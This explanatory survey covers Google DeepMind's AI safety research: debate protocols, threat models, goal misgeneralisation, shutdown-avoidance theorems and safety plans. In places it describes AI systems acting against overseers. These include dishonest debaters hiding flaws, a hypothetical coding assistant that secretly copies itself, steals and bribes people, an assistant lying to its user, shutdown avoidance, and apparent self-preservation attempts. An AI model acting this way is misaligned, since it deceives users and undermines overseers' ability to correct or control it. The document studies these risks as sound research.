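Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate, because an honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking a proof. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss because, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. The debater repeatedly picks a subclaim that is probably true if the desired answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. After enough repetitions, the debater has either arrived at something true or collected many useful falsehoods.

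Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that optimal play might be beyond real debaters. Barnes and Christiano added that people could exploit this in ordinary language, fairly generally. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find any flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws. They believed many important decisions could not be justified by either kind. They recommended further work on machine learning or theory over more human experiments.

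### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, all at Google DeepMind, deals with obfuscation by making Alice write out her complete argument. Under the paper's simplest rules, each step must be small enough for a person to check. Bob reads the whole argument and names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Writing out every step prevents Alice from hiding a flaw in a part that nobody has expanded.

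"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that if the argument takes T steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't depend on T, so checking a 10,000-page contract takes no more of them than checking a ten-page one.

Complexity theorists had long known how a weak verifier can check the work of a single powerful prover, but their methods need a precise definition of the task, so the main theorems fail if the task depends on a black box such as human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by having two provers compete.

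Since people disagree with one another and with themselves, the main theorem treats each human judgement as random. It assumes that changing the probability of every judgement by at most ε changes the probability of the final answer by less than Kε. The number of human judgements needed is then proportional to K², and the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that rate. K could be as large as T, in which case the protocol doesn't reduce the number of human judgements needed.

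In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice has to select studies without clear flaws. She excludes one study and estimates a 3/4 probability that a human rater would call it flawed. When Bob disputes this, several raters judge the study, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them call it flawed.

The published protocol requires a constant but very large number of judgements of the disputed step. The number is 192d² log 100, where d is 150K, so it is about 20 million when K = 1. The theorem concerns how the number grows, so a more careful analysis might greatly reduce it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs. The constants are different in the Lean version, which they say they wrote mainly to learn the language.

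The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that those judgements contain only random errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions.

The most serious limitation is the length of the written argument. An AI system might solve a problem in a few steps that rely on concepts people don't have. Brown-Cohen (2024) points out in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* that the version people can judge may then be far too long for the system to produce. Shah and colleagues were dissatisfied with doubly-efficient debate for the same reason. They wanted the honest debater's work to depend on the length of the argument as an AI system would judge it, and said they were working on this.

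### Probabilities instead of accusations

That work became Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Debaters again explore only one path through a large argument, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice is the prover, and Bob is an estimator who says how likely each claim is to be true:

1. Alice answers the question. Bob gives his own probability for the claim, and Alice gets a small reward if a random draw from his estimate agrees with her answer.
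2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low, or declines to bet. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. Together they imply a new probability for the original claim. If it has moved in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the change. If it has moved the other way, she loses.
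4. Alice chooses a subclaim and they repeat the last two steps for it. In the final round, the judge's verdict takes the place of Bob's new probability.

Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when both debaters know that it isn't. She divides the candidates for its smallest factor into 100 ranges and claims, for each range, that the factor isn't there. One of these claims is false, but neither debater knows which. For simplicity, suppose also that the judge can check a single range.

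Under the 2018 rules, Bob has to pick a range. He picks a wrong one 99 times out of 100, so Alice nearly always wins with a false claim. Under the new rules, Bob says that the number is certainly not prime and that the factor is equally likely to be in any range. His estimates are consistent with each other, so Alice earns nothing in the first round. She then picks a range, which Bob has said is empty with probability 0.99. If she bets that 0.99 is too low, she gains 0.01 when the range is empty and loses 0.99 when it isn't. Her average gain is

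0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Betting that 0.99 is too high also gives zero on average. Bob only had to admit that he didn't know where the factor was, and Alice can't profit from this because she doesn't know either. If she did, she could pick the right range and win the bet. But the theorem allows Bob's computation to consult Alice's strategy, so he could use what she knows.

### Why arguments have to be stable

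Bob could misuse the same tactic. Suppose the number is prime, and an honest Alice knows that all 100 ranges are empty. Bob insists that it isn't prime and spreads his doubt evenly, giving each range a 0.99 probability of being empty. His conclusion is completely wrong, but his error on each range is only 0.01. If Alice bets that 0.99 is too low for a range, she is certain to win but gains only 0.01.

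Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest Alice to have a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Alice's argument about the ranges has ρ = 100, because a 1% chance of error in each range can make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

The paper's example of a stable argument is the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. If two thirds of them do, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. To deny the majority with certainty, Bob has to give at least one positive study a 25% chance of being wrong, even if he spreads the error evenly across them. Alice can pick that study and gain 0.25 if it is sound.

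The main theorem has two parts. If d is the depth to which Alice splits the question, an honest Alice who can answer all her subclaims and has a ρ-stable argument can expect a payoff of at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹

against any Bob. This guarantee allows for a small fraction of questions on which the conditions fail. The other part covers any Alice, honest or not. Some Bob who uses moderately more computation than she does can hold her average payoff to at most

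P(Alice's answer is right)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a margin that Bob can reduce by working harder. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice can expect at least 1/256. An Alice who is right 70% of the time gets at most 0.7/256 plus the margin, so she does better by becoming more accurate. Developers could also look at her average payoff to see whether training had succeeded.

If Alice's argument is unstable, Bob can win even when her claim is true, so the protocol errs by rejecting true claims rather than accepting false ones. This is the safer mistake, but it excludes many true claims. Mathematical arguments can be unstable because one bad line can make a proof fail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and reserve probabilities for matters such as scientific evidence. An honest Alice needs only one stable argument, so she can drop an unstable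 argument if she knows a stable one.

The bound on Bob's extra work is less reassuring because it contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims into which Alice splits each claim. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a small fixed number. But the protocol saves most when ρ is much smaller than q, which requires q to be reasonably large. The bound is an upper limit, and they ask whether anyone can prove a matching lower bound.

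The theorem also proves only that a suitable Bob exists. Its proof constructs him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the truth, which nobody has for the questions that matter. Training would have to find a similar Bob without access to the truth. The incentive result also assumes that training reaches an equilibrium in which Bob responds to a fixed strategy from Alice, and Alice chooses the strategy that does best against his response.

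In the version dated July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly. Three of the six authors, Lijie Chen of Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin, found and fixed the error.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for the problems covered by the PSPACE result and somewhat beyond, a judge needs to look at only about log n places in the debate, where n is the length of the question. Doubling the question's length therefore adds only a fixed number of places. The result concerns the judge's time and does not make it easier for an honest debater to find a flaw.

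### Language models as judges

By 2024, language models were good enough for debates in natural language, and Google DeepMind tried them out without training them to debate or judge. Shah and colleagues reported three disappointments:

- Where the debaters could see information that the judge couldn't, theory suggested that debate should be about as good as giving the judge the information. It was significantly worse.
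- Where everybody had the same information, weak judges who read a debate did no better than weak judges who didn't.
- There was only limited evidence that stronger debaters made judges much more accurate. Shah and colleagues say that this has to happen if debate is to succeed in the long run.

The researchers thought the debaters' arguments were quite good, and their explanation was that the models were bad at judging. They planned to train the judges to imitate human judges better, then train the debaters, and see whether the gaps closed.

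The explanation is plausible, but it was based on an impression rather than a measurement. It also leaves the theory largely untested, because the theorems apply to debaters who have learned to play well before a judge who meets some minimum standard, and these experiments had neither. Even so, a company that wanted to use debate would have to produce both, and the results gave little sign that ordinary models were close to meeting these conditions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the experimental literature more favourably, saying it shows some positive signs on standard datasets.

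Theory could also influence which experiments the company runs. Shah and colleagues expected that a protocol able to explore long arguments efficiently would change what they tested. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ended their paper with advice for such tests, including letting Alice choose where the debate goes and rewarding her for spotting inconsistencies in Bob's estimates. It is not public whether anyone at Google DeepMind followed this advice. In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar wrote that most of the team's work on amplified oversight, its name for helping weak overseers supervise strong systems, was unpublished empirical work on versions of debate. They did not report using debate to train a released model.

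They did describe a separate study of people checking AI systems' factual claims. Evidence gathered by an AI system helped the checkers a lot, but showing them the system's reasoning and confidence as well could make them trust it too much and become less accurate. Debaters would presumably also give judges a lot of reasoning and express a lot of confidence.

Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that current models can manage only a couple of turns of adversarial argument before their accuracy decays, whereas people can debate for hours. For this reason, he did not infer much about far more capable systems from present experiments. He also said there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments, a year after the first version of the prover-estimator debate paper, which he co-wrote.

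### How debate theory moved with its authors

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who wrote the 2018 proposal, all left OpenAI. Amodei co-founded Anthropic, and Christiano left in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on theory. Irving moved to DeepMind, which produced the next major debate theorems. He writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind before he joined the British government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute.

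Irving's move to government didn't end the work at Google DeepMind. The July 2026 version of the prover-estimator paper still listed Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, his co-authors on doubly-efficient debate, at the company. Irving did his part of that paper at the institute, and the other three authors were at universities. By then, research on debate theory had been going on for eight years, though no single company had employed the people doing it throughout.

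In 2026 Irving left the institute for family reasons and co-founded Resolution, the nonprofit that launched in June as Sequent. It plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, and debate is one of several theoretical approaches it wants to pursue. Its founders considered joining an AI company but decided against it, partly because it is easier to raise an alarm from outside, and partly because they believe safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. They also worried that urgent work on current systems would draw them in even if a company promised them freedom to do something else. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the companies do hardly any theory. He has worked at two of them, but he is also raising money for an organisation whose case depends on that claim being true.

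## Google DeepMind's papers on how AI systems could come to cause catastrophe

Debate and MONA are worth using only if training could produce a system that misleads the people overseeing it. Starting in 2022, DeepMind's safety researchers also published papers on how that could happen and how it could end in catastrophe. One includes a short theorem and another includes experiments, but the papers consist mostly of argument.

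On 1 November 2022, Zac Kenton, Rohin Shah and six colleagues posted "Clarifying AI X-risk" on LessWrong, along with a review of other people's threat models. X-risk, or existential risk, means human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. To decide which research projects were worth doing, the team sorted the threat models by what goes wrong technically and how that leads to catastrophe. Victoria Krakovna, one of the eight, collected the team's posts on the subject in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022).

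The technical cause can be specification gaming, in which training feedback rewards something a competent and well-meaning system would not have done. It can also be goal misgeneralisation, in which the feedback is right but the system learns a different goal that also fits the feedback. The catastrophe then comes either from a single misaligned system that seeks power or from many systems interacting.

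Most of the threat models in the review end with a power-seeking system. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith splits the argument into six claims that must all be true, and his probabilities for them imply a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. OpenAI's Richard Ngo gives a similar account in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). Andrew Critch, by contrast, describes a catastrophe that no single system causes. Automated companies compete to produce more until they have used up the farmland, water and air that people need, and the outcome hardly depends on which companies take part.

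Kenton and colleagues settled on a path to catastrophe that they all found plausible. In this scenario, specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation together produce a system that plans towards a goal its developers didn't intend. The system seeks power because power helps with almost any goal, and it deceives its overseers because they would otherwise stop it.

A commenter thought some steps in this chain were unnecessary. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers already favours answers that fool the raters, whether or not the model plans anything. If businesses then hand most of the economy to such models, the result could be disastrous even if no model seeks power. One of the authors replied that he put the odds at about 20 to 1 that a catastrophe from misalignment would involve explicit deception. He added that a system that deceives people must in some sense know that it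 is doing what they don't want, which gives researchers knowledge they can try to extract. That is a good reason to study deception but not evidence that it is likely, and the 20 to 1 was a guess. An author who later endorsed the chain again was still unsure whether this kind of deception would arise in language models.

*Cheat sheet of AI X-risk*, written during an internship at EffiSciences, calls the classification inadequate because some of the threat models need finer distinctions between technical causes.

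### Systems that competently do the wrong thing

Goal misgeneralisation was the newer of the two causes. DeepMind had published a paper on it the month before, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which defines it by behaviour and does not require the system to contain anything like a goal. In a new situation, the system is still capable of doing what its designers intended, but it competently does something else that would also have worked in training. The system counts as capable if a little further training or a better prompt would be enough to get the intended behaviour.

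The researchers' main example of goal misgeneralisation is an agent in a simulated 3D world that has to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. It gains reward for each correct visit and loses reward for each wrong one. During training it often had a partner that already knew the order, and it learned to follow this partner. The researchers then swapped in a partner that always visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the new partner, skilfully avoiding obstacles but repeatedly losing reward, although it could observe its losses. It did much worse than an agent that moved at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure but not goal misgeneralisation.

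Other DeepMind researchers had built that agent for a different purpose. Shah, Varma and colleagues designed three more examples themselves:

- An agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields for protection. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, when there are nearly always monsters about. In episodes of 200 steps it went on collecting shields after the monsters had gone, at the expense of apples, although shields had never earned it any reward. Agents that trained on episodes of 100 steps did not do this.
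- An agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when fewer are left. As it got better at chopping, it cut down almost all of them. It then earned next to nothing for a long time before it learned restraint.
- The researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which it had to ask for two unknown numbers before doing a sum. When they asked it to add 6 and 2, it asked what 6 was, and only then gave the answer.

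The tree example fits the definition least well, because an agent that needs so long to learn restraint was arguably not yet capable of it. The researchers themselves doubt a fifth example, in which OpenAI's InstructGPT gave detailed advice on shoplifting. The model may have learned to be informative whatever the question, but OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness before harmlessness, so the feedback could have been at fault.

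More varied training often fixes the problem. It worked for the apple collector and in CoinRun, a game in which an agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level ran past the coin when it was somewhere else. But developers have to guess which features of the training situation might change. Shah, Varma and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic that learns to book restaurants rather than whatever its user prefers. During the pandemic, it talks her out of a video call by falsely telling her that vaccinated people can't catch the virus.

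Their catastrophic example is a programming assistant that learns to make people click the button that accepts its code. For a long time, the best way to get clicks is to write good code. Once the assistant understands that it is an AI system under supervision, it secretly copies itself, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click. The researchers call the story quite implausible as written, but know of no technical reason it couldn't happen.

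The experiments support only the beginning of this story, by showing that a system given correct feedback can still learn to do the wrong thing well. The thief also needs to make plans to achieve a goal that persists across situations, which is more than the paper's definition requires. An agent that follows its partner into penalties shows no sign that it would lie to keep following. The researchers also say that they designed most of their examples to display the problem, so those examples can't show how common it is.

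*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper from outside the company, uses the concept and treats reward tampering as one possible form of it.

### Counting the goals that favour avoiding shutdown

Mathematical work on the link from a wrong goal to power-seeking began outside DeepMind. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and four colleagues, defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. It proves that in many environments the best policy for most reward functions keeps options open, for instance by avoiding shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, extends this to many agents that don't choose optimally, if changing their goal can easily change their choice. Turner and Tadepalli were both at Oregon State University, though Turner later joined Google DeepMind.

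Developers don't choose reward functions at random, so what is true of "most reward functions" is a weak basis for predictions. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) instead counted only the goals that fit an agent's training. They call these the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function under which the trained agent's actions in training were the best available. In the game CoinRun, the set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

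In an invented example, a robot has only ever worked in one warehouse. Its owners then put it in an unfamiliar building, where it can switch itself off or go into one of three rooms and stay there. Suppose its goal gives 100 points to one of these four states and 1 point to each of the others. It collects a room's points at every step but the points for being off only once. Each step counts for 10% less than the step before, so one point per step for ever is worth

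1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

If the robot gets the 100 points for being off, switching off is worth 100 and going to a room is worth 10, so it switches off. If it gets them for being in one of the three rooms, going to that room is worth 1,000 and switching off is worth 1, so it goes to the room. Its work in the warehouse fits all four goals equally well, because it had never been off or in any of the rooms. It avoids shutdown under three of the four goals. With 99 rooms, it would avoid shutdown under 99 goals out of 100.

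The general proof swaps rewards in the same way. Let V be the discounted number of visits the robot can make to a room, which is 10 in the example. If switching off is best, then

r(off) ≥ V × r(room).

V is greater than 1, so being off must have a higher reward than the room. Now swap the two rewards. The room is worth V × r(off), which is more than r(off), while switching off is worth only the room's old, smaller reward. The robot therefore avoids shutdown under the new goal. Each of the n rooms gives a different swap, so every goal that favours shutdown comes with n goals that don't, and the share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown is at least

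n/(n + 1).

This is a minimum. If the lesser rewards in the example were 20 points instead of 1, any room would be worth at least 200, and the robot would avoid shutdown under all four goals.

Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like others to relax. They assume that the environment is finite, that rewards are never negative, that the agent cares enough about the future, and that it can't get back from the new situation to anything it saw in training. They also assume that the agent has learned a goal, and that the goal was picked at random from the goals compatible with its training.

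The last assumption is the easiest to challenge. The theorem is about the share of possible goals, which is a probability only if every goal is equally likely. A network that has learned to value something in the warehouse will probably value similar things elsewhere, and if it has learned to do what its operators ask, it may switch off when they ask. Carlsmith discusses a related objection, that training systems not to seek power may not be very hard if developers try, and that human evolution involved no such effort. He still expects systems that plan strategically towards bad goals to seek power by default. The theorem does show that good behaviour in training isn't enough to establish that the robot will switch off. Someone who expects it to do so has to explain why its training would carry over, and nobody yet understands generalisation well enough to guarantee that.

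The goal must also still be compatible with training after the swap. It is if the robot could reach the building only because its owners moved it there. But if the robot could have walked from the warehouse into one of those rooms, its behaviour in training might not have been the best available under a goal that gives the room 100 points, because walking there could have scored more.

Avoiding shutdown also falls far short of taking power from people. The robot in the example stands in a room, and the proof doesn't show it disabling a switch that someone else controls. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues more generally that theorems with substantial assumptions about goals or environments give limited support to the claim that power is useful for nearly any goal. Its author expects such results to predict more about agents that have a chance of absolute or nearly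 absolute power.

The most important assumption for language models is that the system pursues a goal at all. Shah and colleagues acknowledged in their 2024 summary of the team's work that the paper "still assumes" this. *Goal Misgeneralization* can't justify the assumption, because its definition covers systems that merely behave as if they had a goal.

### A safety plan and its assumptions

In the same summary, the team said it was mapping the logical structure of misalignment risk so that its research would cover the gaps. Shah, Irpan and colleagues published the result in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The paper uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Its 30 authors include Everitt, Brown-Cohen, Farquhar, Kenton and Krakovna, who had all worked on the company's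 theoretical or threat-model papers.

They sort risks by the kind of response each one needs rather than by the kind of damage:

| Risk | What happens | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user sets out to cause harm | A hacker uses the system to attack infrastructure | Keep dangerous capabilities away from such users |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions | It gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong | Train it better, and limit the damage if that fails |
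| Mistakes | The system causes harm without realising it | It overloads a power line that needed maintenance | Out of scope, because ordinary safety engineering should work |
| Structural risks | People, organisations and AI systems interact badly and no single one is at fault | People gradually lose influence over society | Out of scope, because it needs new norms and institutions |

The plan has two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train a system that pursues the intended goal, using AI systems to help judge its work, and look for situations where the training might not carry over. In case this fails, they also treat the system as a possibly hostile insider, restricting what it can do and monitoring it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues say their discussion most resembles one Anthropic published in 2023, but with more emphasis on robust training, monitoring and security.

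The plan depends on five assumptions:

- Developers will keep building the most advanced AI with roughly today's methods, so safety measures should suit those methods.
- AI systems won't stop improving when they reach human level, so people can't supervise them unaided.
- Nobody knows when very powerful systems will arrive, but it could be by 2030. Safety measures therefore have to be ready for use at short notice.
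- AI systems may speed up AI research, which then produces better AI systems. Safety research may have to use them too in order to keep up.
- Capabilities won't jump far ahead of the computing power and research that go into them. Researchers can then test their methods as they go, and leave the problems of much more powerful systems until later.

Because of the assumption about timing, Shah, Irpan and colleagues mostly chose measures that developers can add to current training. They write that some approaches could offer more robust theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time. They name agent foundations and formal methods among the longer-term bets also worth funding, but the plan does not rely on them.

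The assumption that progress will be gradual lets Shah, Irpan and colleagues postpone dealing with whole categories of risk. One is goal drift, in which a system's goals change as it reasons and learns after training. They postponed it partly because AI systems were poor at picking up new skills on the spot, citing ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy and AI systems found hard. They say researchers should keep monitoring this ability to notice when goal drift becomes more plausible.

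Google DeepMind's researchers assume that AI capabilities will improve gradually relative to the resources used to develop them, not relative to time. This gives less protection than it seems to. If automated research multiplied those resources within a few months, capabilities could change very quickly without violating the assumption. The researchers propose using AI systems to accelerate safety research as well, though they say it is hard to predict whether safety or capabilities research would benefit more.

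The paper also discusses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. A developer could argue that the system is unable to cause severe harm, that its supervisors would catch harmful behaviour, that its training gave it the right incentives, or that people understand its workings well enough to certify it. Goal misgeneralisation is a serious problem for the argument from incentives, since a developer can reward the right behaviour throughout training and still produce a system with the wrong goal. Researchers are far from being able to make the argument from understanding.

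### Dangerous groups of harmless agents

Shah, Irpan and colleagues admit that their plan for misuse would fail if dangerous capabilities came from combining parts that anyone could rebuild. Eight months later, five Google DeepMind researchers, including Sébastien Krier, who also co-wrote the earlier paper, considered a wider version of that possibility in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). They argue that general intelligence might first appear in a network of AI agents, none of which has it alone, and call this patchwork AGI.

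Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report written by a group of AI agents. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse trends, and a coordinating agent assigns the work and combines the results. None of them could have written the report alone. The researchers think economics favours such arrangements, because the best model is too expensive for most tasks and businesses will buy cheaper specialists. A better coordinator could suddenly make the whole network much more capable, and this might go unnoticed because developers test individual systems. The researchers suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems no member can solve alone, and for clusters of agents that stay in close contact.

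The report is weak evidence for the hypothesis. Its agents differ mainly in their tools, and a single agent with all of the tools might do equally well. Tomašev and colleagues also point to the limits of individual agents, noting that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. But as single systems improve, a patchwork becomes less likely to reach AGI first, although the argument from cost still applies.

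Tomašev and colleagues propose a defence with four layers: rules for the market in which agents trade, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The market would be a sandbox, separate from the open internet and the real financial system, and people would check what agents do before it affects anything outside. The sandbox idea comes from *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which says that by default agents would join the existing human economy. Companies want agents that can book, buy and pay for things, so a sandbox would cut the same cheap connections that would create a patchwork. Tomašev and colleagues say the layers are robust only if they tend not to fail together, but they also expect that many agents may be copies of one model. If copies of that model also did the monitoring, a single flaw could get through more than one layer.

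### The misalignment section of the Frontier Safety Framework

Any effect of these papers on the company should be easiest to see in the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy for severe risks from its most capable models. The framework sets levels of dangerous capability, and Google tests its models against them and prepares safeguards for any that come close. When Shah and colleagues described the first version in 2024, the work had concentrated on misuse, and threat models for misalignment were still in progress. The second version added a section on misalignment, which Shah and Farquhar say was the first in any company's framework of this kind. They distinguish misalignment from the risks of autonomous systems and automated AI research, but acknowledge that these overlap.

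No published account traces the section to a particular paper. The evidence for a connection is that the same team wrote the threat models and did much of the work on the first framework, and was developing misalignment threat models before the section appeared. Shah and Farquhar say the 2025 approach paper and a later plan, the *GDM AI Control Roadmap*, helped organise the team's own work.

Google now tests its models for abilities relevant to misaligned power-seeking. Its framework report on Gemini 3 Pro covers instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out what would help to achieve a goal, which the team tests with evaluations of stealth and situational awareness. Shah and Farquhar say the framework as a whole led Google to start developing safeguards well before it needed them, but their example is a safeguard against misuse. They don't report that Google delayed any release or changed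 any training because of the misalignment section.

These evaluations measure what a model could do, so their results don't depend on whether it has a goal or would avoid shutdown. A model that can't evade its overseers is safe in this respect whatever goals it has learned. Shah, Irpan and colleagues warned in 2025 that this argument might soon stop applying. Google would then need to argue that its models are safe on the basis of supervision, incentives or understanding, and the disputed questions about which goals models learn would matter much more.

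## How Google DeepMind's theoretical work changed between 2024 and 2026

Many of the Google DeepMind papers discussed so far came from what is now its AGI Safety and Alignment Team, whose leaders have published two summaries of its work. Shah and colleagues posted the first on LessWrong on 20 August 2024 (a Substack copy is headed October 2024), and Shah and Farquhar posted the second in July 2026. Both are insiders' accounts, so they are more reliable about what the team works on than about how much it has achieved.

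In 2024 Google DeepMind's safety team had three main bets: amplified oversight (including debate), tests for dangerous capabilities, and interpretability. In a post that year, Shah and colleagues gave debate theory and causal research separate headings and described causal research as a long-running stream. The team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 before the post was published.

By 2026 Shah and Farquhar described the team as "fully in the midgame" and more focused on "landing things in production". They wrote that this was a recent change, and that the team had historically worked on conceptual approaches to alignment that it thought could scale to superintelligence. It had avoided Gemini's current priorities because these took a lot of effort and seemed to be poor analogies for future risks.

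### Three reasons for working on current models

Shah and Farquhar give these reasons for the change:

- **Transfer.** Current models are probably similar to the future systems that could greatly accelerate AI research, so progress in aligning one has a good chance of carrying over to the other.
- **Path dependence.** What developers do now may affect how well aligned later systems are.
- **Short timelines.** Near-future Gemini models might themselves drive AI research, and then those are the models that somebody has to align.

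The transfer argument concerns systems that could automate research rather than superintelligence. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, say the team typically has in mind systems with roughly human "raw intelligence" and advantages such as speed. They also expect much of the work on current systems not to generalise to the systems that pose significant risks. Both statements can be true if the team can tell in advance which projects will carry over, but neither post gives evidence that it can.

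Path dependence is a good reason to act early, but it doesn't favour engineering over theory. Shah and Farquhar give the example of chain of thought, which is readable largely because models are trained on human writing. If companies adopt designs that lose this readability, they may find it hard to go back. Somebody therefore has to work out which designs would lose it before companies build them, and the team answered that question with a formal definition.

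The argument from short timelines treats work on present models as insurance, so it holds even if short timelines aren't likely. Shah apparently doesn't think they are likely. In an interview recorded in December 2025, he told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that he expected years, not months, between the first automated AI researchers and a full intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. The argument justifies some work on present models but doesn't settle how much. Of the three arguments, it also counts most against slow mathematical work, because a five-year programme won't help if the decisive models arrive in two years.

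Farquhar and Shah also admit a more ordinary motive, which is that they think their focus on future systems has probably made them late to useful work on current ones.

### Getting changes into Gemini

Shah gave Wiblin a practical explanation that has little to do with forecasts. Gemini is a single set of model weights that has to follow instructions, run fast, speak many languages and meet perhaps a hundred other requirements. A change that makes it safer can make it worse at meeting any of the others, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time. Shah said his team had plenty of ideas and knew what to do, and that the hard part was implementing it. Over the past year or two, he said, the team had needed people to get the obvious method into the product more than people to work out the ideal one and write a paper about it.

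This is a reason to hire engineers even for someone who values theory highly. Shah added that conceptual ability and research taste still mattered. But according to the hiring post, every researcher must be a fairly skilled engineer, and most applicants who decline to use coding agents are expected to fail the engineering interviews. A pure mathematician would have trouble getting hired through that process, however much the team values theory.

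The clearest product of the new approach is a group called Deep Alignment, which looks for projects that are likely to generalise to future systems and works with the Gemini teams to get them into production. Shah and Farquhar list three of its studies, all on post-training, the stage that turns a model that has learned to predict text into an assistant. The first attributes Gemini's safety behaviour to supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses example answers. The second is about why simple ways of filtering those examples fail. The third is an attempt to instil good traits by training on artificial documents. Shah and Farquhar don't name a Deep Alignment project that has reached a released model.

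### What happened to each line of research

Causal research still had its own section in 2026, but its aim had changed. In 2024 Shah and colleagues presented it mainly as a way to design safe systems by understanding their incentives. Two years later, Shah and Farquhar described it as a study of how much experiments can reveal about an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. Their examples are the 2025 theorem that general agents contain world models and the team's methods for measuring goal-directedness in language models. They hope to turn these into a general theory of "behavioural interpretability", with practical tools.

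Debate theory produced one named new protocol, prover-estimator debate, although most of the team's work on debate is now experimental.

The sharpest change was in interpretability. In 2024 the team concentrated on sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each item matches a concept people recognise. The team had just released a set covering every layer of two open Gemma 2 models. It then tried sparse autoencoders on various practical tasks, got mostly negative results and moved most of its effort to other work. Its interpretability researchers now choose practical problems and measure progress on proxy tasks. In one investigation, they found that a model's apparent attempts at self-preservation came from ambiguous instructions.

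Interpretability was already experimental, so this change was not a move away from mathematics. By 2024 the team had also dropped another experimental programme. In that programme, it had explained "grokking", in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data, and new predictions based on the explanation had proved correct. The team stopped investing in the programme because other work looked more promising and the hoped-for safety benefits had mostly not appeared. Work on causal theory continued after both decisions, although neither account mentions a product that uses it. It may have continued because it needed little of the company's staff time, since people outside the company did much of the work.

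### How Opaque Serial Depth is defined

The team also began studying when a model's reasoning has to pass through the text it writes. A transformer, the network design behind most language models, processes text through a fixed stack of layers. Information can travel up the stack and from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) to later ones, but a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A long enough chain of consecutive steps therefore has to pass through the written text, which is one reason to expect the chain of thought to be informative on hard problems.

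Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, made this argument precise. Counting layers would be too vague, because nobody has settled what counts as a layer in a new design. They instead used circuit depth, a concept from complexity theory. A circuit breaks a computation into gates, each of which does something simple, such as adding or multiplying two numbers or applying a function to one number. The depth of a network that computes a function f is

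Depth(f) = min over circuits C for f of (the longest path in C),

where C may have at most polynomially many gates in the number of the network's parameters. Without that limit, an enormous table of stored answers could make a long computation look short.

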